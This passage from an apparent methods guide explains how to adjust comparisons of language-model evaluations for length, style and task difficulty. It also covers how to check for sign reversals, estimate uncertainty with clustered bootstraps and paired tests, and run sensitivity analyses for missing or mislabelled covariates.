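When Hu and colleagues moved from a range of 600–800 words to 800–1,000, GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate fell by 4 points, but its adjusted win rate fell by 18, from 54.3% to 36.2%. Few answers in the longer range can have been close in length to the original references, so the adjusted figure depended heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

A developer could also exploit the lack of overlap. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The only full-length answers left were good ones, so the regression predicted that the model would do well at full length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, and the adjusted rate was 25.9%. A penalty on large length coefficients reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

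D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose prompting the model for shorter or longer answers, so that the data cover the length of interest. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) puts a word limit in every prompt, equal to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. An answer over the limit loses automatically.

This makes the length requirement explicit, but the result then depends on how well a model follows it. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49.3% of prompts and won 29.2% of its comparisons, while Llama 3 70B exceeded it on 10.2% and won 38.5%. Among answers within the limit, however, GPT-4 Turbo won about 58% and Llama 3 about 43%. The overall win rates are the right comparison for a user with a strict limit, but the win rates within the limit are not a fair measure of quality, because the choice of model affects which answers are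 counted. GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit most often when it was above 200 words, so the two models' answers within the limit are to different sets of prompts. Asking both models for several lengths on every prompt would make it easier to find a pair of answers of similar length for each prompt.

### Style adjustment in public arenas

In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), introduced rankings adjusted for length and formatting. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method, which adds style to the usual regression for votes:

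log odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + style coefficients × style differences

The style features are answer length and the counts of headers, bold passages and lists. The difference in length between the two answers is divided by their combined length, so 20 extra tokens count for more when the answers are short.

Suppose A beats B in 55% of votes (log odds of 0.20) and always writes 600 tokens to B's 400. The length difference, divided by the total length, is 200/1,000 = 0.2. If the length coefficient is 1.5, length accounts for 0.30 of the log odds, and the adjusted log odds are −0.10. At equal length, the regression predicts that A would win 47.5% of votes.

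The coefficient of 1.5 in this example must come from votes on other pairs, since A and B never write answers of equal length. Arena uses one length coefficient for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates one for each. A shared coefficient makes better use of the data when a model's answers vary little in length. But it assumes that extra length wins votes equally for every model, even if one model's extra text is useful explanation and another's is padding.

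In the 2024 results, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose considerably. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place. Length had by far the largest effect of any style feature. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length can accompany real quality, for example when a model explains its reasoning step by step, and that their regression doesn't separate the two. They planned to use randomised trials to separate them.

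In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to the emotional tone of answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival arena that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Loading time is a different kind of covariate from formatting, because users may reasonably prefer a faster model.

In 2026, Arena publishes rankings both with and without style adjustment for text, vision, search and documents. It does not publish both versions for web development or for image and video generation. In the first four categories, a reader can compare the two versions to see whether two current models change places. Arena released its ranking software in February 2026 and, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also releases some of the votes, so an analyst can adjust for length alone or leave a feature that users care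 about out of the adjustment. A model's rank can also change between months because Arena changed its method, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records these method changes.

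## Checking for a reversal, step by step

This procedure checks whether the model that leads in the raw comparison still leads after adjustment, and how strongly the data support that result. It uses the example from the opening section, in which the new version solved 70% of its 200 tasks and the old version solved 45% of a different 200. The raw difference is +25 percentage points, and the difference adjusted for difficulty is −5.

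### 1. Write down the question and the main specification

The first step, before fitting any regression, is to write down the question, the covariates, the target weights and how to count missing runs. In the example, the question is which version would solve more tasks if both attempted the same ones, half easy and half hard. The regression includes difficulty because separate teams chose the tasks, and it omits tokens and response length because they depend on the version. A run that times out counts as a failure.

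Writing down the planned regression first makes it harder for analysts to pick whichever one gives the sign they prefer. Tsao and colleagues cite a survey by Lenz and Sahn, which found that more than 30% of the articles it examined in the *American Journal of Political Science* relied on added covariates to make an insignificant finding significant. None of those articles disclosed or justified this. Analysts can still fit other regressions later, but should label them as additions. If the published covariates differ from the planned ones without explanation, readers have reason to ask what the planned regression showed.

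The plan should also state whether the result is about these particular tasks or about similar tasks in general. NIST notes that evaluators often leave this unclear, although the two need different methods for estimating uncertainty. In the example, we care about similar tasks in general, so chance variation in which tasks the teams picked counts as a source of error.

It also helps to name the smallest difference that would matter, say 3 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Jerry Kaplan, 2026) set a bound like this before testing whether cheaper ways of running a model make its answers worse. The analysis script also contained predictions for every method before the test runs began.

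### 2. Tabulate coverage and inspect the overlap

Checking for a reversal includes counting the runs, distinct tasks and missing scores for each version at each covariate value. If a version has no runs at a covariate value, any adjusted figure for that kind of task is an extrapolation.

None of the four cells in the example is empty, but the new version has only 40 runs on hard tasks and the old version only 40 on easy tasks. These two cells contain 20% of the runs but account for 78% of the variance of the adjusted difference. The total of 400 runs therefore makes the adjusted comparison look more precise than it is.

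Two model versions can overlap on each covariate separately but not on combinations of covariates. Suppose the new version attempted easy Python tasks and hard Java tasks, while the old version attempted hard Python tasks and easy Java tasks. Both versions attempted tasks at each difficulty and in each language, but they have no combination of difficulty and language in common. A regression with separate terms for difficulty and language would still give a coefficient on version, so it's worth tabulating the combinations too.

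When overlap is poor, analysts usually drop the tasks that only one version attempted or rely on the regression to extrapolate. *Decomposing Inequalities using Machine Learning and Overcoming Common Support Issues* (Flachaire and Picard, 2025) presents a method for splitting a gap between two groups into explained and unexplained parts without doing either, but filling an empty cell still requires new runs.

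### 3. Fit both regressions on identical rows

Dropping rows can change the sign before any adjustment takes place. Suppose the new version's team labelled all 40 of its hard tasks but only 10 of its 160 easy ones, while the old version's team labelled everything. The regression with difficulty drops the 150 unlabelled runs. If the new version solved 8 of the 10 labelled easy tasks, this is the result:

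| | New version | Old version | New minus old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, all runs | 140 of 200 (70%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | +25 points |
| Raw, labelled runs only | 20 of 50 (40%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | −5 points |
| Adjusted, labelled runs only | | | −5 points |

The missing labels caused the whole change between the first and last rows. Adjusting for difficulty had no effect, because hard tasks make up 80% of the labelled tasks for both versions. Someone who saw only those two rows would wrongly conclude that the adjustment reversed the sign.

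Calculate the raw difference twice, once on all runs and once on the rows the adjusted regression uses. If the two differ by more than a point or so, find out why the rows are missing before interpreting anything else. In this example, someone could label the other 150 tasks. The problem would be worse if reviewers had labelled only the tasks the new version failed.

### 4. Attribute the change to each covariate

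The adjustment moved the estimate by 30 points, all of it due to difficulty, the only covariate. When there are several covariates, analysts often add them one at a time and credit each with the change it produces. Gelbach (2016), in *When Do Covariates Matter?*, criticises this practice because the credit depends on the order in which covariates are added when they are correlated.

To see this in the example, suppose the logs also record whether a task involves a large codebase. For both versions, 70% of hard tasks and 20% of easy ones do. The regression with both covariates gives −40 points for a hard task, −20 for a large codebase and −5 for the new version.

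| Points credited to | Difficulty entered first | Codebase entered first | Gelbach's decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 30.0 | 19.7 | 24 |
| Large codebase | 0.0 | 10.3 | 6 |

Gelbach's decomposition uses only the regression that contains every covariate, so there is no need to choose an order for adding them. Using the identity from the arithmetic section, it multiplies each covariate's coefficient by the difference in that covariate's average between the versions. The new version's share of hard tasks was 60 percentage points lower and its share of large codebases was 30 points lower, so task difficulty contributes −40 × −0.6 = 24 and codebase size contributes −20 × −0.3 = 6. The contribution of domain is the sum of the contributions of its 0/1 variables.

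*How much do Covariates Matter?*, a page in the documentation for the Python regression package PyFixest, shows the same problem in real wage data. Men earn 0.474 log points more than women before adjustment and 0.410 more after adjusting for six covariates. Ethnicity accounts for 0.038 of the change if it is added first and 0.022 if it is added last. The decomposition attributes 0.023 to ethnicity.

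The package's output labels the raw difference the "direct effect" and the adjusted one the "full effect". These terms don't correspond to direct and total effects in a causal diagram. Some of the intervals in the documentation also exclude their own estimates. For example, the interval for ethnicity runs from 0.0170 to 0.0200, but the estimate is 0.0227. Calculating intervals separately, as in step 6, is safer.

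The decomposition shows which covariates account for the change, but whether adjusting for them was fair depends on the question and on each covariate's role. Large contributions with opposite signs can mean that two covariates are too closely related for the regression to separate their effects.

### 5. Show the difference in every stratum

A single figure, raw or adjusted, can hide a version that is much better at one kind of task and slightly worse at the rest. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) tests a method for shortening the record that an AI agent keeps of its own work. On 260 tasks, the method raised the average score by 1.9 points:

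| Domain | Tasks | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 80 | −6.4 points |
| Office | 50 | −4.2 |
| Security | 60 | +22.9 |
| Web | 70 | −2.2 |
| All | 260 | +1.9 |

The gain comes entirely from security. If security made up less than about 16% of a user's work, with the other domains in the same proportions, the method would lower the average score.

In the running example, the gap is −5 points in both strata, with a standard error of 6.5 on easy tasks and 8.2 on hard ones. The identical gaps are weak evidence that the new version is equally far behind on both, because the difference between them has a standard error of 10.4 points. The true gaps could easily be 15 points apart.

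Strata are often small enough for the usual formulas to fail. If the old version had solved all 40 of its easy tasks, the standard formula would give its success rate a standard error of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these formulas on simulated benchmarks with known success rates. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and ordinary bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. They recommend Wilson's interval or a simple Bayesian one. For 40 successes in 40 tasks, Wilson's interval is 91% to 100%. Many current benchmarks have samples this small. They mention one with 15 competition problems and another with about 300 problems in 23 categories, some of which have fewer than three problems.

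### 6. Resample tasks to find the uncertainty

If we treat attempts as independent, the standard error is 4.8 points for the raw difference and about 5.2 for the adjusted difference. We also need the uncertainty of the change between them, and the *bootstrap* estimates all three. Software draws 200 tasks with replacement from each version's list, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all, then recalculates both differences and the change between them. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results for each quantity form its interval.

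The interval is about 16 to 34 points for the raw difference, −15 to +5 for the adjusted difference, and 23 to 37 for the change. The change is clearly above zero and large enough to account for all 25 points of the raw lead, so the task mix explains that lead. But the data don't establish a true reversal, because the interval for the adjusted difference includes zero and the new version is ahead in about one resample in six. The data also don't show that the versions are equally good, because the same interval extends far beyond the 3 points chosen in step 1.

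Each repetition has to calculate both estimates from the same resampled tasks. *A Free Knob* (2026) pairs its comparisons this way when it compares model differences before and after a calibration step. In the example, the change between the two estimates has a standard error of 3.7 points. Combining the estimates' own standard errors, 4.8 and 5.2, as if they came from separate data would give 7.1.

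#### Repeated runs and related tasks

Repeated attempts at one task give less information than attempts at different tasks. In a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of office-style work for AI agents, repeated trials of a task had a correlation of 0.48. Suppose each version's 200 attempts were four runs at each of 50 tasks, and runs of the same task had that correlation within each difficulty group. The standard error of the adjusted difference would then rise from 5.2 to 8.1 points.

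The remedy is to resample whole tasks, keeping all runs of each task together. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) warns that resampling individual runs greatly understates the uncertainty. It resamples the scenarios within each app, then the settings within each scenario, and then the runs.

Related tasks need the same treatment. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses results from Anthropic's models to calculate *clustered standard errors*, which allow for correlation within groups of questions. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, where many questions share a passage, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which repeats each mathematics problem in several languages. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Jerry Kaplan asks each question in six wordings and resamples whole questions. Kaplan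 cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

Whether to cluster by subject is less obvious. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro. The models ranked fourth and fifth were 6.6 points apart, a gap that 432 questions would be enough to detect reliably if questions were independent. Clustering by the benchmark's 14 subjects raised the number needed to 13,621, more than the benchmark's 12,032 questions, because the gap was concentrated in certain subjects. The larger number applies if the 14 subjects stand for a wider range. If a user cares only about these 14, they are strata, and it is better to report the gap in each.

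The same choice arises for task difficulty. *AgentHPOBench* (2026) keeps the number of tasks in each category fixed when it resamples. In the example, this lowers the standard error of the raw difference from 4.8 to 4.3 points and leaves the standard error of the adjusted difference at 5.2. Fixing the numbers is appropriate if a repeat of the evaluation would have the same task mix. Here the two teams might well have chosen a different mix, so 4.8 is the safer figure.

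#### Paired comparisons

When both versions attempt the same tasks, the analyst can subtract their scores task by task. Much of the luck in which tasks were chosen then cancels out, since a hard task lowers both scores. Miller gives the formula

paired standard error = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the two versions' standard errors and r is the correlation between their scores on the same tasks. If both standard errors are 2.5 points and r is 0.5, the paired standard error is 2.5 points, compared with 3.5 without pairing. In a bootstrap, pairing means drawing one set of tasks and using it for both versions. The running example can't benefit from this, because the versions have no tasks in common.

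Kotawala compared 40 pairs of results on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that a paired test typically needed fewer than half as many questions as an unpaired one.

A mixed model, a regression that treats tasks as random draws, can also do this and can handle uneven coverage, but it is easy to specify incorrectly. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) first fitted a model to 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions with a term for each subject but none for each question. The standard error of a difference between models was 1.57 points, about the same as without pairing. Adding a term for each question reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a paired test.

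#### What a small benchmark can resolve

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates how large a gap between two models must be to count as significant on HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions. If each model solves about half the questions, the gap must be at least 11 points without pairing and 8 with pairing. If the evaluator also averages many runs per question, the threshold falls to between 2 and 4 points. This is because a model's answers to the same question vary from run to run, which Wang finds usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does.

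When a gap only just reaches significance, a repeat of the evaluation would miss a true gap of that size about half the time. Kotawala therefore divides the number of questions by the number needed to detect a gap of the observed size 80% of the time. A ratio below 1 means that the benchmark is too small to detect such a gap that reliably. The ratio was below 1 for 11 of the 40 leaderboard pairs. These included every pair within 2 points of each other and no pair more than 5 points apart.

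For the adjusted difference in the running example, the ratio is about 0.12. Reliably detecting a 5-point gap with the same lopsided task mix would take about 3,400 runs instead of 400.

Testing many pairs of models also creates false findings. In simulations by Mandujano Reyes with four equally good models, at least one of the six pairwise tests was significant 19% of the time. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, corrects for this across all pairs and can also resample whole clusters. An analyst who tries several covariates should be equally cautious about one that reverses the sign.

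### 7. Test the pipeline on cases with known answers

The first test compares a model with itself. It divides some of the old version's runs into two artificial versions with the same mix of easy and hard runs as the real comparison. The artificial "new" version gets 32 easy and 8 hard runs, chosen at random, and the "old" one gets 8 easy and 32 hard. Over many random splits, the raw difference should average about +30 points, even though both sides are the same model. The adjusted difference should average zero.

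If the average isn't zero, the code has a mistake, such as difficulty labels attached to the wrong tasks. If the average is zero but far more than 5% of the splits give a significant difference, the standard errors are too small. When tasks have repeated runs, all the runs of a task should go to the same artificial version, as in the real data. Kotawala checked the subject clustering similarly by replacing the subjects with random groups of questions, and the clustering then had no effect, as it should.

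Splitting existing runs can't reveal problems that affect a whole batch, such as a change to the test server. To find these, the evaluator has to run an unchanged model again. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) ran the same AI agent twice on customer-service tasks, three days apart. The two success rates were identical, but the interval for their difference ran from −7.0 to +7.3 points. The paper therefore treats differences of a few points on that benchmark as ordinary variation.

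Jerry Kaplan's study of more efficient inference added a second check of this kind. One method it tested provably leaves the distribution of a model's answers unchanged, so any measured loss of quality would have to come from the test software. The check exposed two defects that would otherwise have looked like real effects.

The second test checks whether the pipeline can find a real advantage. It keeps the actual run counts but uses simulated scores, with the new version solving 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and the old version solving 85% and 35%, so the true advantage is +5 points. Over many simulated datasets, the adjusted difference should average +5, and about 95% of the intervals should contain +5.

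The adjusted advantage is significant in only about 16% of the simulated datasets and has the wrong sign in about 17%. Running the simulation before the evaluation would have shown that 400 runs with this mix were too few to establish or rule out a 5-point difference.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) ran simulations with no effect and with a planted effect of known size before measuring any model. The simulations showed that one simple comparison would have been misleading, so the study used a different baseline.

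Simulated scores follow whatever rules the analyst gives them, so a deliberate change to a real model is a harder test. In the paper on disposition drift, Jerry Kaplan fine-tuned models on medical advice and varied how much of it was harmful. When one model reasoned before answering, its answers barely changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers changed steadily as the harmful share rose. An evaluator who tested only with reasoning on could have concluded that the training had almost no effect.

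### 8. Run the missing cells

All the adjusted figures so far depend on the assumption that "hard" means the same thing for both teams. The direct way to check this is to run each version on the other version's 200 tasks. This takes another 400 runs and gives a fully crossed design with 400 tasks, half easy and half hard.

Suppose the new version solves 30% of its own team's hard tasks but 42% of the 160 hard tasks the other team chose. The other team's hard tasks were easier, so comparing its 30% with the old version's 35% was unfair. On those same 160 tasks, the new version is ahead by 7 points, 42% to 35%.

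If the success rates instead stay as they were, the difference is still −5 points. With a correlation of 0.5 between the versions' scores, its standard error falls to 2.5 and the interval runs from −9.8 to −0.2, which is barely enough to establish that the new version is worse. But even if the true gap is −5 points, an evaluation of this size would produce a significant result only about half the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 765 tasks, or 1,530 runs, less than half the number the lopsided design would need.

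An evaluator who can't do all 400 extra runs should start by running the new version on the other team's hard tasks. The new version has only 40 runs on hard tasks, and those account for almost half of the variance in the adjusted difference. If the old version is no longer available, running the new one on all of the old one's tasks still gives a paired comparison, but on a mix of tasks that is 80% hard. In either case, the evaluator should also repeat a few of the earlier runs to check that the test set-up hasn't changed.

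### Pseudocode and a reporting table

This pseudocode covers steps 3 to 6 and the split test from step 7. A cluster is a task with all its runs, or a group of related tasks.

```
rows = runs with a recorded score, version, cluster and covariates
print raw difference on all runs, and on rows

function estimates(data):
    raw      = coefficient on version in: score ~ version
    adjusted = coefficient on version in: score ~ version + covariates
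    for each covariate k:
        contribution[k] = coefficient on k in the adjusted regression
                          × (new version's mean of k − old version's mean of k)
    check that raw = adjusted + sum of contributions
    strata   = new minus old within each stratum
    return raw, adjusted, raw − adjusted, contributions, strata

result = estimates(rows)

repeat 10,000 times:
    if the versions share tasks: draw clusters once, for both versions
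    otherwise: draw clusters separately for each version
    store estimates(all runs in the drawn clusters)
intervals = 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of each stored estimate

repeat 1,000 times:
    split one version's clusters at random into two artificial versions,
        with the real versions' shares of each stratum
    store estimates(split)
check that the stored adjusted differences average zero
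```

Miller recommends publishing the number of questions and clusters with each score, and the difference, standard error and interval for each pair of models. The table below adds what a reader needs to judge an adjustment. Its entries describe the example before step 8. If the versions share tasks, the table should also give the correlation between their scores.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Question | Which version solves more when both get the same tasks, half easy and half hard? |
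| Main specification | score ~ version + difficulty, chosen before the analysis |
| Data | 200 runs per version on 400 different tasks, no rows dropped, smallest cell 40 runs |
| Raw difference | +25 points (standard error 4.8, 95% interval 15.6 to 34.4) |
| Adjusted difference | −5 points (5.2, −15.2 to 5.2) |
| Change | 30 points (3.7, 22.7 to 37.3), all from difficulty |
| Easy tasks | −5 points (6.5, −17.7 to 7.7) |
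| Hard tasks | −5 points (8.2, −21.0 to 11.0) |
| Split test | Raw difference averages +30 points, adjusted difference averages 0 |
| Missing cells | Not yet run |
| Conclusion | The task mix explains the raw lead. The data don't establish which version is better |

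## Covariates that are missing, mismeasured or chosen afterwards

The checks so far assume that the logs contain the relevant covariates, that their values are correct, and that the analyst chose them before seeing the results. If any of these assumptions fails, the adjusted difference can have the wrong sign even when the regression is run correctly.

### How strong a missing covariate would have to be

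Suppose a company has logs of 1,000 customer requests handled by each of two versions of a model. After adjusting for difficulty and domain, the new version leads by 6 points, with a standard error of 2. The logs don't record how much detail customers gave. If the customers who switched to the new version first also write more detailed requests, the extra detail could explain the lead.

The company can't adjust for detail without measuring it, but it can work out how strong a confounder detail would have to be to cancel the lead. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, summarise the answer in a *robustness value*. It needs only the t-statistic on version and the regression's degrees of freedom (df), which is the number of runs minus the number of coefficients. Here t is 3 and, with six coefficients, df is 1,994:

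f = |t| / √df = 0.067

robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²) = 0.065

Adjusting for detail would cancel the lead if detail explained 6.5% of the variation in version that remains after accounting for difficulty and domain, and 6.5% of the variation in score that remains after also accounting for version. If it explained more of both and favoured the new version, the sign would reverse. A covariate that explains less than 6.5% of both can't reverse the sign.

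Suppose half of all requests are detailed. The new version's lead would disappear if about 63% of its requests were detailed, compared with 37% of the old version's, and detail raised the success rate by 24 points. Someone who knows the customers can judge whether that is plausible.

When a covariate is above 6.5% on one side and below it on the other, the company needs the full formula:

change in the estimate = standard error × √(df × S × V / (1 − V))

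S is the share of the remaining variation in score that the covariate explains, and V is the share of the remaining variation in version that it explains. When S is 20%, the lead falls from 6 points to 2 if V is 1%, and becomes a 1-point deficit if V is 3%.

Cinelli and Hazlett recommend reporting two more figures. The first is how strong a covariate would have to be to make the lead statistically insignificant. Here it would need to explain only 2.3% of the remaining variation in score and the same share in version. The second is how much of the remaining variation in version a covariate would have to explain to cancel the lead if it explained all the remaining variation in score. Here that is just 0.45%.

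These limits also hold for several missing covariates acting together, and for a measured covariate that the regression includes in too simple a form, such as a two-level difficulty label. The limits assume that the analyst should adjust for the missing covariate. If detail were a mediator, because the new version asks customers for more information, it would be a mistake to cancel the lead by adjusting for detail.

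*Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) adapts the method to cases where whole groups receive the same treatment, such as when a company gives each customer a single version. The calculation then uses group averages, so the percentages describe differences between customers rather than between requests.

### What measured covariates say about missing ones

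Few people know intuitively whether 6.5% is a lot, so analysts often compare the missing covariate with a measured one. Suppose difficulty explains 1% of the variation in version in the company's logs and 8% of the remaining variation in score. By Cinelli and Hazlett's bound, a missing covariate as strong as difficulty would lower the lead by at most 2.7 points. A missing covariate would have to be more than twice as strong as difficulty to reverse the sign.

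The comparison doesn't show that customers' detail matters less than difficulty. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) notes a warning in the research on these methods that bias from measured covariates may not indicate the bias from unmeasured ones. Logs contain whatever was easy to record, so a crude difficulty label may matter less than something that wasn't recorded.

The argument has to come from knowledge of how each version got its runs. Cinelli and Hazlett give an example from a study of whether being injured in attacks on villages in Darfur changed people's support for peace. The estimate has a robustness value of 13.9%. They argue that, within a village, gender was the most visible thing attackers could have used to choose victims. A missing covariate three times as strong as gender would still leave about a third of the estimated effect, although the remaining effect might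 no longer be statistically significant. A reader who thinks the attackers chose victims by wealth or politics can reject that argument and still accept the numbers.

The result in the running example is much more fragile. Its adjusted difference of −5 points has a robustness value of 4.5%. By comparison, difficulty explains 36% of the variation in version and 17.5% of the variation in score that version leaves unexplained. A second covariate far weaker than difficulty could therefore put the new version ahead.

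Comparing a missing covariate's strength with that of a measured one can also mislead. Cinelli and Hazlett show that the missing covariate distorts the strength estimate that many analysts read straight off the regression, so they derive a formal bound. Errors in the measured covariate make it look weaker than it is, so a missing covariate "as strong as difficulty" sounds less harmful than it should. Measured and missing covariates may also be correlated, since hard requests probably need more detail. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (2022) develops a measure that allows for this correlation. A robustness figure is hard to interpret without the assumptions behind it. In one of the paper's examples, missing covariates need 3% of the measured covariates' strength to overturn a result, but 54% if the analyst also limits how much the missing ones can affect the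 outcome.

### Oster's measure and the jump past zero

Economists often use a different measure, which Emily Oster published in 2019. It formalises the old rule of thumb that if adding covariates explains much more of the variation in the outcome but barely changes the estimate, further covariates probably won't change it much either.

Suppose a new version's lead falls from 10 points to 6 after adjustment, and the regression's R² (the share of variation in score it explains) rises from 0.05 to 0.25. If missing covariates are related to version in the same way as the measured ones, and one further technical assumption holds, including them would keep changing the estimate in proportion to the rise in R². An analyst who thinks the missing covariates would raise R² to 0.325 expects a further change of −4 × 0.075/0.20 = −1.5 points, leaving a lead of 4.5. With an R² of 1, the further change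 is −15 points and the new version trails by 9. An R² of 1 is unrealistic for most AI evaluations, because a model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. But the sign of the estimate depends on the R² the analyst assumes, and many papers report only one value.

The measure, called *delta*, compares missing with measured covariates by dividing one slope by another. The denominator is the slope from regressing version on a weighted sum of the measured covariates, where each covariate's weight is its coefficient in the regression that contains everything. The numerator is the corresponding slope for the missing covariates. Researchers usually report the delta at which the estimate would be exactly zero, and treat a result as robust if that delta is above 1.

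*The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* (Masten and Poirier, 2022) shows that the delta needed to reduce an effect to exactly zero can be badly misleading about the sign. It reanalyses a study of 229 German towns and cities, which found that more people joined the Nazi party in places with more clubs and associations. Reducing the effect to exactly zero required a delta of −32, which makes the finding look extremely robust, but a delta of 0.586 was enough to make the effect negative.

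The estimate can go from positive to negative without passing through zero because a given delta doesn't determine a single estimate. The estimate has to solve a cubic equation, which can have up to three solutions. As delta increases from 0, a negative solution can appear while the original positive one is still there. The set of possible estimates then includes positive and negative values but not zero.

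The large negative solutions come from missing covariates that almost duplicate the version. Suppose the new version nearly always ran on one test server and the old version on another, and nobody recorded the server. A 6-point lead could then reflect a version effect of +6 and no server effect, or a version effect of −40 and a server effect of +46. As the version effect becomes more negative, the coefficients on the measured and missing covariates grow in size. The two slopes whose ratio is delta shrink towards zero at the same rate, so delta approaches 1, a value that sounds moderate but allows very large bias.

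Masten and Poirier prove that, unless the analyst limits the size of the bias, the delta needed to change the sign is never above 1, so no sign is robust by the usual cutoff. If the bias is at most twice the original estimate, changing the sign in the study of German towns takes a delta of 2.83 when R² can rise by only 30%, but only 0.676 when R² can rise to 1. They also examined 58 published applications. In more than half of the regressions that had passed the usual test, the reported delta measured robustness to a change of sign only if the researcher already knew the sign.

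Cinelli and Hazlett raise another objection, which Masten and Poirier restate. Delta is a ratio of ratios, so it is 1 whether the missing covariate is ten times more strongly or ten times more weakly related to both version and score than the measured one. The robustness value has neither problem. It limits how strongly the missing covariate can be related to version, and the strength of confounding that brings the estimate to zero is also the strength at which its sign changes. It is therefore the better choice for judging which version is ahead.

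### Wrong difficulty labels

A covariate can be in the logs and still fail to do its job. In the running example, suppose 20% of the easy tasks carry the label "hard" and 20% of the hard tasks carry the label "easy", at random. On average, the table becomes:

| | New version | Old version | New minus old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled easy | 77.1% of 136 | 60.0% of 64 | +17.1 points |
| Labelled hard | 55.0% of 64 | 37.9% of 136 | +17.1 points |
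| Adjusted difference | | | +17.1 points |

The new version trails by 5 points on both kinds of task when the labels are correct, but with these labels it leads by 17 on both, and nothing in the table suggests a reversal. The reversal is hidden because the labels no longer separate easy tasks from hard ones properly. Only 8 of the new version's 136 "easy" tasks are really hard, compared with 32 of the old version's 64.

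As with estimates of training compute, random errors in a single confounder leave part of its effect in the coefficient on version, so the adjusted difference falls between the correct value and the raw one. In this example, mislabeling just 3% of tasks is enough to raise the adjusted difference to zero.

Non-random errors can push the estimate in the opposite direction. If the new version's team labeled 8 of its 40 hard tasks as easy and made no other mistakes, the gap on "easy" tasks would be −7.4 points, which would make the new version look worse than it is.

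An analyst who knows the labelling error rate can correct for it. The new version's 136 "easy" tasks consist of 80% of its truly easy tasks and 20% of its truly hard ones. Since it attempted 200 tasks, the number of truly easy ones is (136 − 0.2 × 200) / 0.6 = 160. The same calculation on solved tasks gives (104.8 − 0.2 × 140) / 0.6 = 128 truly easy tasks solved, and 128 out of 160 is the correct 80%. This works only if labellers make mistakes equally often on solved and failed tasks, so they shouldn't see the results.

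The correction is very sensitive to the assumed error rate. If the analyst assumes 15% when the true rate is 20%, the adjusted difference is still +6 points. Assuming 25% gives the old version an impossible 114% success rate on easy tasks, which reveals the mistake. An expert who rechecks 100 labels can estimate a 20% error rate only to within about 8 points either way, so a check that small isn't enough.

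Repeated labelling reduces the errors themselves. If several people label each task independently, each with a 20% chance of being wrong, the majority label does better:

| Labellers per task | Wrong majority labels | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | +17.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4% | +9.4 |
| 5 | 5.8% | +4.1 |
| 7 | 3.3% | +0.6 |
| 9 | 2.0% | −1.5 |

It takes nine labellers to recover the right sign, and the estimate is still 3.5 points off.

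Two labels per task can be enough if the analyst uses them differently. Two independent labellers who are each wrong 20% of the time disagree on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of tasks, so the analyst can estimate the error rate from the rate of disagreement. The analyst can also run an *instrumental-variables regression* without knowing the error rate. It predicts the first label from the second label and the version, then uses the prediction in place of the first label. In this example the coefficient on version is −5 on average, but the standard error rises from about 5 points to about 10.

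All of these methods require the labellers' mistakes to be independent. If the labellers all underestimate the difficulty of the same tasks, they will agree and still be wrong. Three copies of one language model used as labellers are likely to have this problem.

### Searching for a covariate that flips the sign

An analyst who wants a particular answer can try covariates until one gives it, which Hu and Yang call "sign hacking". Their main theorem is that, whatever the data, the probability that at least one candidate covariate flips a chosen sign approaches 1 as the number of candidates grows. The candidates must be varied enough that some are independent of one another given the data and can point in any direction when the regression's variables are treated as vectors, but they don't need to have any effect on the outcome.

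Hu and Yang prove that with enough candidate covariates, a search can find one for which the flipped coefficient is significant, the covariate itself is significant, and a standard test supports including it. The usual checks on a regression therefore don't protect against sign reversals found this way.

Their simulations tested when this is practical, using an outcome that rose with each of two variables. The search went through up to 100 million columns of random noise for one that made the first coefficient negative and kept the second positive. With 20 observations, weak effects and little correlation between the variables, a million columns were enough in 94.5% of the datasets that had started with the right signs. With 100 observations and stronger effects, 100 million columns were enough only when the two variables were highly correlated, and then only 11% of the time. The negative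 coefficient was statistically significant in fewer than 1% of the flips.

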